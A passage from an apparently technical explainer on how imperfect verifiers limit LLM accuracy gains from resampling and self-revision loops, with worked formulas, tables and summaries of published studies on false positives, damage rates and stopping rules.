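If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, false rejections lower accuracy too, because each one leads to another sample, which may be a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose 40% of sampled answers are correct and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong ones. Cutting the share of correct answers it accepts from 90% to 45% lowers final accuracy from 86% to 75%. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, the same cut lowers final accuracy from 50% to 33%, which is below the 40% expected with no verifier. A verifier makes accuracy worse whenever it accepts a smaller share of correct answers than of wrong ones, as GPT-4 did when it judged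 graph colourings.

False rejections do more harm when the number of attempts is limited. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues for a model to fix. A model scored each proposed fix, and the system discarded those that scored below 0.5. With one attempt per issue, this lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them.

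### Small budgets hide the limit

Suppose now that the loop may draw at most N answers and fails if the verifier accepts none of them. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given draw, tp + f(1 − p), then the loop finds something to accept with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Iyengar shows that

accuracy after N draws = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here is what this gives for the hard question, with p = 5% and t = 90%:

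| Most draws allowed | f = 0 | f = 10% | f = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 60.2% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 32.1% | 7.3% |

The verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers is less than half a point behind the sound one with two draws, but 67 points behind with 100. Iyengar proves that the gap cannot exceed N × f, so a fairly good verifier looks perfect when the number of draws is small.

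Extrapolating from a small trial can overestimate the accuracy that more samples will give. The chance that at least one of N answers is right often grows as a power law, a smooth curve that keeps rising for thousands of samples. Iyengar fitted such a curve to the success of a simulated imperfect verifier over 32 samples per problem, then compared its predictions with the results for up to 8,192 samples. The predictions missed by 7.6 percentage points on average, because the curve kept rising after the real results had levelled off. A forecast from the formula, using error rates estimated from the same 32 samples, missed by 1.9 points.

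The formula's advantage over the power law was much smaller when the verifier was a set of real tests. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the formula's error was 2.1 points and the power law's was 2.8.

### Moving the acceptance threshold

So far t and f have been fixed, but many verifiers give a score, and whoever runs the loop sets the threshold for accepting an answer. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting t against f for every threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

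Here are three thresholds for one invented verifier, with p = 40%:

| Threshold | f | t | t/f | Final accuracy | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 98% | 1.6 | 52% | 1.3 |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | 8 | 84% | 2.6 |
| Strict | 1% | 30% | 30 | 95% | 7.9 |

The strict threshold gives the best accuracy even though it rejects most right answers, because f falls faster than t. On the graph, t/f is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. If the curve is concave (bends steadily downwards), this line gets steeper as the threshold rises.

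How far can this go? Dorner and colleagues prove that the answer depends on the slope of the curve at the origin. If that slope is m, then as the threshold rises and the average number of draws grows without limit, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

If the invented curve were a straight line from the origin to its strict point, m would be 30, and no stricter threshold would improve on 95%. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the slope at the origin is infinite or if the verifier scores some right answers above every wrong one. At high compute, accuracy therefore depends on the verifier's few most confident verdicts, and a wrong answer with a perfect score lowers it more than many wrong answers with middling scores.

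The first gains depend on the other end of the curve, where a lenient threshold removes only the lowest-scoring answers. Early progress therefore depends on whether nearly all of those answers are wrong. If a verifier reliably rejected obvious nonsense but could barely distinguish subtle errors from correct solutions, accuracy would improve quickly and then stall.

Dorner and colleagues formalize this. For any nonzero accuracy measured up to some amount of compute, there are verifiers that would produce the same measurements but lead to 0% accuracy with more compute, and others that would lead to 100%. If the curve of accuracy against compute has to be concave, accuracy can't fall. But if it was still rising at the last measurement, it could either level off there or go to 100%.

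The scores can be used in two ways. Rejection sampling here means drawing answers until one has a score that passes the threshold. Best-of-N always draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

With a perfect verifier and a 40% chance that each answer is correct (p = 40%), rejection sampling reaches 100% accuracy after 2.5 draws on average, while best-of-2 reaches 64% and best-of-3 reaches 78%. Best-of-N is less accurate because it keeps drawing on questions where it already has a correct answer and stops too early on the others. Rejection sampling's advantage disappears as compute grows, because both methods approach the same accuracy limit. Best-of-N is easier to run, since the number of draws is fixed in advance and they can all be made in parallel.

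Dorner and colleagues tested the theory using open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged five scores per answer. They drew 1,000 answers for each of a handful of questions, and the formulas closely predicted the results. On one grade-school arithmetic question, best-of-N accuracy was nearly the same with each verifier up to three draws, but differed between verifiers with more draws.

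The theory covers single questions, so the researchers also ran both methods on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. Rejection sampling was more accurate at low compute, but best-of-N caught up as compute increased. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter verifiers did equally well with few samples, so a short trial would have missed the larger verifier's advantage, which appeared only with more samples.

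The best threshold also depends on the budget. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method used no verifier when the budget was one attempt per issue, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

### Code that passes the tests and is still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) popularized the idea that false positives limit the accuracy resampling can reach, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. At the time, resampling had raised hopes that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one with enough attempts. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two similar sets of short programming problems.

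Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which check a program's output for particular inputs. These original tests served as the verifier, while a much larger set, HumanEval+ or MBPP+, determined which programs were really correct. For example, one problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which used only integers, but failed the larger set.

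The researchers drew at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then calculated how often the programs that passed the original tests were correct. This is the accuracy that unlimited resampling would reach. It was lower for weaker models, and for several of them it was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against these tests would let them match GPT-4o.

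Much of the effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor, but such problems were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct.

Stroebl and colleagues summarise this as weaker models producing more false positives. Their rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong (1 − precision), not f. But Iyengar measured f on HumanEval and found that it rose with model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

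The two findings are compatible, because precision also depends on p. Suppose that the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With the measured values of f, precision is 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are much better at passing the tests, but it makes far fewer of them. (Perhaps its remaining mistakes are mostly the rare cases that short test suites miss.)

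A measured f therefore applies to a particular pair of generator and verifier, and can't safely be carried over to a new generator. Adjusting the threshold can help for verifiers that give scores, but a fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers more often from the larger model than from the smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, that number fell to 9.

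### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong answer does harm. They gave a reward of 1 for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for returning a wrong one that had passed the tests, and gave nothing if no program passed. Attempts carried no penalty. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

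If attempts carry no penalty themselves, retrying a single question does harm only if the first attempt was also a mistake. An attempt is worthwhile if the odds that an accepted answer is right are greater than the penalty for a wrong one, and with independent draws these odds are the same every time. The best policy would therefore be either to keep resampling until an answer passes or not to start at all.

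False positives limit accuracy because questions differ in difficulty, and the easy ones are accepted sooner. An appendix to the paper models this with figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+. In the model, 58% of the problems are easy (an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt) and 42% are hard (a 13% chance). The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. The odds that an accepted program is correct are therefore about 27 to 1 for an easy problem and 0.6 to 1 for a hard one.

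After one failed attempt, 83% of the problems still in the loop are hard. With a penalty of 1, a second attempt is barely worthwhile and a third isn't. With a penalty of 2, the loop should stop after one attempt, and with a penalty of 10, no attempt is worthwhile.

A few attempts aren't always enough. For Code Llama and some other models, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose more slowly, so the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. These results also come from a verifier that had human-written tests and no false negatives. A verifier with model-written tests may well reject correct programs too.

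### Experiments that weaken the verifier on purpose

Comparing existing verifiers doesn't isolate the effect of f, since they differ in other ways. Several studies from 2026 set the error rate directly.

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with different false positive rates for 28 competitive programming problems that Qwen3-8B solves between 0.2% and 69% of the time. For each problem, they drew 512 programs and ran the full set of tests to find out which were wrong. They then chose small groups of tests that together rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs, giving verifiers with false positive rates of roughly 75%, 50% and 25%. They also included a verifier that accepted everything and three that used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both.

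Drawing more programs raised the accuracy of rejection sampling mainly when the verifier was strong, as the formula predicts. If the generator solves a problem 10% of the time and the verifier accepts every right program and 25% of wrong ones, accuracy on that problem can't exceed 31%, however many programs the generator writes.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) covers much smaller error rates on much harder problems. It examines how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. With a reliable verifier, using a related model's past results to choose which unsolved problem to try next raised the share of problems solved by up to 14 percentage points over trying each in turn. Bae then introduced verifier errors on four sets of problems where the models' average success rates ranged from 1% to 9%.

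| Simulated error | Effect on the gain from choosing problems well |
|---|---|
| Accepts 2% of wrong answers | Falls by about 40% |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers | Almost disappears (0.6 points at most) |
| Rejects 20% of right answers | Unchanged within 0.2 points, or larger |

A problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer, even if the answer is wrong. With f = 5%, a problem the generator cannot solve has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. Bae concludes that the false positive rate has to be well below the rate at which the generator solves the problems. The experiment measures the benefit of one way of sharing attempts, not the accuracy of a single loop, but Bae's condition agrees with the approximation p/(p + f).

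False positives can help in one narrow sense. *More Bang for the Buck*, a 2026 paper on fixed inference budgets, simulated verifier errors for a method that keeps working on hard problems until the verifier accepts an answer. At intermediate budgets, some false positives increased the number of problems the method solved correctly, because they ended its work on hard problems sooner and left more attempts for the others. The answers accepted this way for the hard problems were still wrong.

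A verifier's effect on accuracy also depends on which errors it makes, not just how many. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, a 2026 paper on verifiers in voting systems, researchers randomly flipped a strong verifier's correct verdicts until it was only as accurate as a weaker one. The degraded verifier still improved a voting system's accuracy by 11.5 points, while the naturally weaker one, whose errors were correlated with the voters' errors, reduced accuracy by 24.5 points.

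### Predicting the gain from one round of checks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the verifier gain, the most that resampling can add to accuracy. If final accuracy equals precision, one round of checking is enough to estimate this gain. In the first example, with p = 40%, t = 90% and f = 10%, the gain is 86% − 40%, or 46 percentage points. Raising f to 60% reduces it to 10 points.

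A related paper helps to explain what the gain depends on. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, calculate how far resampling falls short of an ideal method, using t − f, a quantity known as Youden's index. Rearranging their result gives

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) × average draws.

The gain is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. The gain is also small when p is close to 0 or 1, because there are few right answers to find or few wrong ones to remove. For a given likelihood ratio L, the largest gain is (√L − 1)/(√L + 1), which occurs when p = 1/(1 + √L). A verifier with a ratio of 9 can therefore add at most 50 percentage points, which happens when the generator is right 25% of the time, while a verifier with a ratio of 1.5 can add at most about 10.

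Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, against actual resampling. They took 12 models, the three smallest from each of four families, and paired every model as generator with every model as verifier, for 144 pairs. For each problem, the generator drew answers until the verifier accepted one. If the verifier rejected ten answers, the loop kept the last one. They then compared the improvement in accuracy with the verifier gain, averaging each pair's results over the test datasets, which ranged from Sudoku to social science.

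Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. This is expected because verifier gain describes unlimited resampling. Even ten attempts can be too few. For example, when p = 5%, t = 90% and f = 10%, the verifier rejects all ten answers 22% of the time.

The check supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models. Lu and colleagues mostly use it this way, for instance to compare verifiers from the generator's own family with those from other families. The check gives weaker support for using the gain to predict how many percentage points accuracy will improve, because the correlation could be strong even if every prediction were much too high, and averaging over datasets hides errors on individual datasets.

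Predictions from one round of checks are likely to be too high, because the round pools easy and hard questions, and the easy ones supply most of the accepted answers. In the earlier mixture of questions with p = 75% and p = 5%, pooled precision is 86%, which implies a gain of 46 points, but unlimited resampling would reach only 64%, a gain of 24 points. If t and f are the same for every question and t is greater than f, pooled precision is always at least as high as the true limit. Calculating precision separately for each question removes this bias, but it takes many answers per question, and on the hardest questions there may be no right answers to check.

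## What changes when the loop revises an answer instead of drawing a new one?

Unlike a fresh draw, a revision depends on the answer it replaces, so two more rates matter. The fix rate, a, is the chance that a revision makes a wrong answer right. The damage rate, d, is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong.

A false positive still ends the loop with a wrong answer, as in resampling, but a false negative now sends a correct answer back for revision, and the generator may make it wrong. If the verifier rejects the wrong revision, a later one may restore the correct answer, but if the verifier accepts it, the loop returns a wrong answer to a question the generator had first answered correctly.

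### The loop in two equations

Let C be the chance that the loop ends with a right answer if its current answer is right, and W the chance that it does if its current answer is wrong. Assume that t, f, a and d are the same in every round and that there is no round limit.

If the current answer is right, the verifier accepts it with probability t and the loop ends well. Otherwise the generator revises it. With probability 1 − d the answer stays right, which puts the loop back where it was, and with probability d it becomes wrong. So

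C = t + (1 − t)[(1 − d)C + dW].

If the current answer is wrong, acceptance ends the loop with an error and adds nothing. Rejection, with probability 1 − f, leads to a revision that fixes the answer with probability a:

W = (1 − f)[aC + (1 − a)W].

The first answer is right with probability p, so the final accuracy is pC + (1 − p)W.

The second equation is easier to understand as a race. In each round, the verifier accepts a wrong answer (probability f), or rejects it and the generator fixes it (probability a(1 − f)), or the answer is still wrong and goes round again. The chance that the fix comes first is

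r = a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + f),

and W = rC. Putting this into the first equation gives

C = t / (t + (1 − t)d(1 − r)).

With a sound verifier, f is zero, so r is 1 and the loop always ends with a right answer, provided the generator can fix errors at all. False rejections and damage then only make the loop run longer.

Resampling is the special case where a = p and d = 1 − p, because a fresh draw is right with probability p regardless of the previous answer. The equations then reduce to the precision formula from the previous section.

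### What the two errors cost

The table applies the equations to a generator that gets 40% of first answers right and has a fix rate of 30%. The rates are invented, so the results only illustrate the mechanism.

| f | t | d | Ends right from a right answer (C) | Ends right from a wrong answer (W) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 98% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 99% | 73% | 83% |
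| 10% | 50% | 20% | 95% | 69% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 98% | 72% | 82% |
| 10% | 50% | 60% | 86% | 63% | 72% |

Cutting the false positive rate from 60% to 10% adds 34 points, nearly all of it from questions the generator first got wrong. At 60%, the verifier usually accepts a wrong answer before the generator fixes it.

False rejections reduce accuracy less here, and the size of the loss depends on the damage rate. Reducing t from 90% to 50% lowers final accuracy by 4 points when revisions spoil 20% of right answers, and by 10 points when they spoil 60%. A much lower t would reduce accuracy more, as it did when GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings.

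Resampling with the same t and f would reach 50% and 86% in the first two rows, slightly more than revision. It does better because most rejected answers are wrong, and a new draw is right 40% of the time, while a revision fixes only 30% of errors. Revision can do better on harder questions. If p is 5% and f is 10%, resampling can reach at most 32%, but a loop that still fixes 30% of errors and damages 20% of right answers would reach 74%. A 30% fix rate is generous here, since a generator that rarely solves a question probably can't often fix its answer either. With a fix rate of 5%, the loop would reach 34%.

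A loop can also lower the accuracy of a good generator's answers. If 95% of first answers are right, the rates in the first row lower accuracy to 94%, while those in the second row raise it to 98%.

### Spotting an error and fixing it

The outcome depends on both f and a, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) collected the wrong answers that three older models gave to 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model judged its own wrong answers under one prompt and tried to correct them under another. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and fixed 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but fixed 29%, which was possible because the second prompt told it to check and correct its work regardless of its earlier verdict.

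Because of that difference, the formula for r gives GPT-3.5 a 54% chance of fixing a wrong answer before accepting it in a loop that revises only after a rejection, and Claude 3 Haiku a 3% chance, although their fix rates are almost the same. Li also suggests that stronger models make errors that are harder to fix, citing DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, which fixed the smallest share of its errors. But it made only 30 errors and fixed 5, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

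*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) covers the opposite case, where the verdict is always correct. Its researchers told five models whether their first answers to four-choice questions were right or wrong, without revealing the right choice. Compared with letting the models reflect unaided, this raised accuracy by between 1.1 points, for DeepSeek-R1, and 7.4 points, for GPT-4o. How often a model corrected an answer it knew to be wrong varied a lot between models. (A model that simply crossed out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33% of its errors, so a fix rate near that level on such questions needn't reflect any skill at revising.)

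### Revising whatever the verdict

Some loops revise for a fixed number of rounds and return the last answer. The verifier may still write critiques, but its verdict no longer decides anything, so t and f drop out. If q is the current accuracy, the accuracy after one more round is

(1 − d)q + a(1 − q).

Accuracy stops changing when the answers fixed balance the answers damaged, at

q = a / (a + d).

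With a = 30% and d = 20%, this limit is 60%. A generator that starts at 40% rises to 50%, then 55%, while one that starts at 90% drops to 75%, then 67.5%. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − a − d, which is one half here.

For the generator in the table's first row, ignoring the verifier would give higher accuracy than following it (60% against 49%). The verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers, so it often ends the loop on errors that further revision would have fixed. If f is 10%, following the verifier gives 83%, well above the 60% from ignoring it.

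Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive and test the same limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They call 1 − d the "confidence level" and a the "critique score". They estimated both from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict the next few rounds. The model was asked the question again in each round, and across a selection from eight models and eight datasets, the predicted curves stayed close to the measured ones over five rounds.

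The theory also implies that the starting accuracy shouldn't affect the limit. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3-8B sets of first answers with accuracies of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value each time. The starting accuracy does matter in a loop that stops on acceptance, because the verifier accepts many first answers before any revision.

They also simulated a perfect verifier by stopping as soon as an answer was right. Accuracy after k rounds is then 1 − (1 − a)^k(1 − p), which approaches 100% as k grows. The measured curve followed this formula too. Because ordinary self-correction levelled off well below that curve, the paper concludes that outside feedback is more promising. However, real outside feedback has false positives, and the experiments don't test a verifier that makes such errors.

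### Why accurate models need a very low damage rate

Another round of revision raises accuracy only if q is below a/(a + d). The same condition can be written as

a/d > q/(1 − q).

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the required ratio of fix rate to damage rate rises steeply with accuracy. To break even, the fix rate has to be 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a model that damaged more than 1 in 19 right answers would lose accuracy even if it fixed every error.

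Three results from Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models show the effect. Each model revised all its answers once. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and task | First answers right | Fix rate | Damage rate | a/(a + d) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
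| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models fixed wrong answers at the same rate, and the larger one spoiled a far smaller share of its right answers. Yet only the larger one lost accuracy, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. The smaller one gained 25.5 points despite spoiling almost a fifth of its right answers. An accurate verifier would have kept most of those answers from being sent back for revision.

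The damage rate has to be especially low for newer models, which start from high accuracy. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same condition to decide whether to revise at all. They tested models on arithmetic, harder mathematics and multi-step yes-or-no questions. Most, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Only o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and their damage rates were below 0.5%. This is roughly consistent with the condition, under which a model with 95% accuracy and a 10% fix rate needs a damage rate below 0.53%.

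Prompts can change both the damage rate and the fix rate. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A larger gain would have needed a higher fix rate. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping the first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change added more damage than fixes.

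Most papers report only accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to work out how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it damages right ones. Reitich uses an example from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before one round of self-correction and 183 after it. GPT-4 might have fixed none of its 9 errors and damaged 8 right answers, or fixed all 9 and damaged 17. If a verifier had protected the right answers, the final score would have been 191 in the first case, no better than without revision, and 200 in the second.

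### A rule for when to stop

The break-even condition can also be applied to one answer at a time. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use the same four rates to decide after each round whether to return the current answer or revise it again. The rule keeps a running estimate, b, of the probability that the current answer is right, and works like this:

1. The verifier judges the current answer eight times.
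2. The rule updates b. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).
3. One more revision would change the chance of being right by (1 − b)a − bd. If this is positive, which means that b is below a/(a + d), the generator revises. Otherwise the loop returns the answer.
4. After a revision, b starts the next round at (1 − d)b + a(1 − b).

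The verifier's error rates determine how much we can learn from eight votes about which side of the step 3 threshold the answer is on, but they don't affect the threshold itself.

In the main experiment, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B wrote, checked and revised answers to 500 GSM8K problems. The measured rates were t = 82%, f = 36%, a = 32% and d = 79%, so the threshold was 29%. Before any votes, b was 70%, the share of first answers that were right. If five of the eight votes accept the answer, b rises to 75% and the loop returns it. If only four do, b falls to 27% and the generator revises. The loop therefore needs only a bare majority to return an answer, even though a single vote from this verifier is weak evidence.

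In practice, nobody knows the four rates beforehand. Wu and colleagues estimated t and f without labels by fitting a model to the vote counts with two groups of answers, one with many acceptances and one with few. They estimated a and d from at most 300 answers they had marked as right or wrong before and after revision.

The 79% damage rate is very high because of how the test was built. The generator revised from a copy of the problem with a changed number or condition, while the verifier saw the original. In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the first answer, $75, was right. Four of eight votes accepted it. In the copy used for revision, the charge applied every 17 minutes, so the generator changed the answer to $40, and six of eight votes accepted that.

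| Policy | Answers right | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 70.0% | 0 |
| Revise until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stopping rule | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Always revise once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |

The paper's headline result is the 60.6-point gap between the stopping rule and five forced revisions. Almost all of that gap comes from not forcing revisions in a setting designed to make them harmful. An ordinary loop that stopped when most votes accepted the answer also avoided nearly all the damage. The rule beat never revising by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +4.8), which may be due to chance. It beat majority voting by 3.2 points, a statistically significant difference.

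The rule did 2.8 points better with estimated rates than with the true ones. The estimated false positive rate was about 19 points too low. If the other estimates were accurate, four acceptances out of eight were then enough to keep a first answer, so the rule revised less often, which helps when revision is this harmful. But the true rates should have led to better decisions, so the statistical model behind the rule is probably wrong in some way. One possible error is its assumption that the eight votes are independent, since they come from the same model looking at the same answer and are likely to share mistakes.

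When the researchers left the problem unaltered, five forced rounds of revision raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, with a damage rate of 2%. Accuracy with the stopping rule was 3 points lower, at 84.5%, because the rule ended revision early.

### A good verifier that the loop ignores

Wu and colleagues also argue that a stronger verifier doesn't remove the danger of revision, but their experiment can't show that a good verifier fails to protect right answers. On GSM8K, they used a process reward model, trained to score the steps of a solution, whose true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 80.5 points. Five forced revisions still reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. Forced revision ignores the verifier's verdict, so the result would have been much the same with any verifier.

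On MATH-500, the process reward model accepted 88% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, while revision fixed 2% of wrong answers and damaged 62% of right ones. Five rounds of forced revision lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 15.0%. With the same rates, the loop equations give an estimated accuracy of 77% for a loop that stops at the first answer the model accepts.

That is still below 79.8%, so part of the argument holds. When revision fixes almost nothing, even a good verifier can't make the loop worthwhile, because its false rejections still put right answers at risk. The GSM8K experiment is consistent with this. With the process reward model and the true rates, the stopping rule scored 66.3%, less than the 72.7% for leaving every answer alone.

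The loop can also decide whether to revise an answer before revising it. Zhang trained classifiers to predict whether revision would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% when the classifier chose. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, using the classifier raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal reasoning task, the classifier blocked the revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on separate data.

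### Keeping the best answer so far

The stopping rule fails if the verifier can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3-8B, checking its own work, accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. The two groups of vote counts overlapped almost completely, and the method estimated the false negative rate at 8% when it was really 61%. The rule therefore treated each rejection as strong evidence of an error and kept sending right answers back for revision. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A larger sample of votes had made the estimate worse.

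For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that doesn't use the four rates. The loop keeps the first answer as its current best and replaces it only with a revision that gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. At the end, the loop returns the current best instead of the latest answer. An answer with four or more acceptances can therefore never be replaced, because a revision would need at least nine.

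| Setting | Never revise | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Keep the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered problems | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problems | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, altered problems | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problems | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The fallback behaves almost like not revising. It prevented the collapse with Llama-3-8B, where returning the answer with the most votes, without requiring a five-vote margin, would have scored 45 points lower. It also missed about half of the improvement available on the unaltered problems. The researchers chose the margin of five by comparing nine margins on the same settings they report, so the results may slightly overstate the fallback's benefit.

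### Where constant rates fail

All of these calculations assume that the fix and damage rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama-3-8B when they re-asked the question each round, but Wu and colleagues found that the fix rate on their unaltered problems fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth. If the first-round rates had held, accuracy on those problems would have been about 94% after five forced rounds, but it was 87.5%. On the altered problems, constant rates would have led accuracy to settle near 29% after a round or two, but it kept falling, to 11.6%.

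The overall fix rate can fall from round to round even if the chance of fixing each question stays the same. If the generator has a 60% chance per round of fixing each of 50 wrong answers and no chance of fixing another 50, the first round fixes 30 of the 100 on average. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 70, or 17%, and the third about 5 of the remaining 58, or 8%. The rate falls because later rounds work mostly on answers the generator can't fix. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* likewise reports that, in runs of up to five passes, revisions after the first added almost nothing.

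Revising an answer that the model can't fix wastes effort, and with an imperfect verifier, each revision also creates another chance that a wrong answer will be accepted. In the example with f = 10%, t = 90% and d = 20%, final accuracy was 83% when every question had a fix rate of 30%. If half the questions instead have a fix rate of 60% and the other half have a fix rate of zero, with p still 40% for both halves, the average fix rate is unchanged but final accuracy is only 65%.

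The rates also change when the loop's inputs change. Wu and colleagues imitated a fault that appears partway through by cutting first answers short and altering the problem from the third round on. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds as the generator completed the unfinished answers, then fell to 12% by the sixth. A model with two constant rates can't produce that rise and fall. The stopping rule, which relied on first-round estimates, ended at 69% accuracy.

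Revision can break programs that already work, and how often it does so can depend on what else the model sees. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model. Predictions of accuracy after revision also get worse when the mix of questions changes. In a test on generated arithmetic problems, predictions based on rates pooled over five difficulty levels had an average error of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same and 7.1 points when all the problems came from a single level. Estimating the rates separately for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8.

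Some theories leave out damage. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a system that writes code and proves properties of it in four stages. Each stage succeeds with probability δ on every attempt and otherwise repeats, so the system is certain to reach a final state called "Verified", after 4/δ attempts on average. The calculation includes no false positive rate, so "Verified" means correct only if the verifier is sound and checks the right property.

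## Does the advantage come from the verifier's strength or its independence?

An external verifier may catch an error because it knows more than the generator or because it makes different mistakes. If making different mistakes is enough, a cheap model from another developer will do, but if strength matters, getting the advantage means paying for a better model. There is evidence for both explanations, but most experiments change strength and independence together. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, replaced small models' self-checks with checks by a larger model from another developer.

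### Two ways to get a low false positive rate

Suppose that a generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Three verifiers, B, C and D, each solve every question themselves and accept the generator's answer if it matches their own. B and C also answer 70 correctly, and D answers more. Most of B's and D's errors repeat the generator's, but most of C's don't.

| | B: equal, similar errors | C: equal, different errors | D: stronger, similar errors |
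|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own accuracy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Both right (accepts) | 64 | 46 | 68 |
| Only the generator right (rejects) | 6 | 24 | 2 |
| Both give the same wrong answer (accepts) | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| Only the verifier right (rejects) | 6 | 24 | 22 |
| f | 80% | 20% | 27% |
| t | 91% | 66% | 97% |
| Precision | 73% | 88% | 89% |

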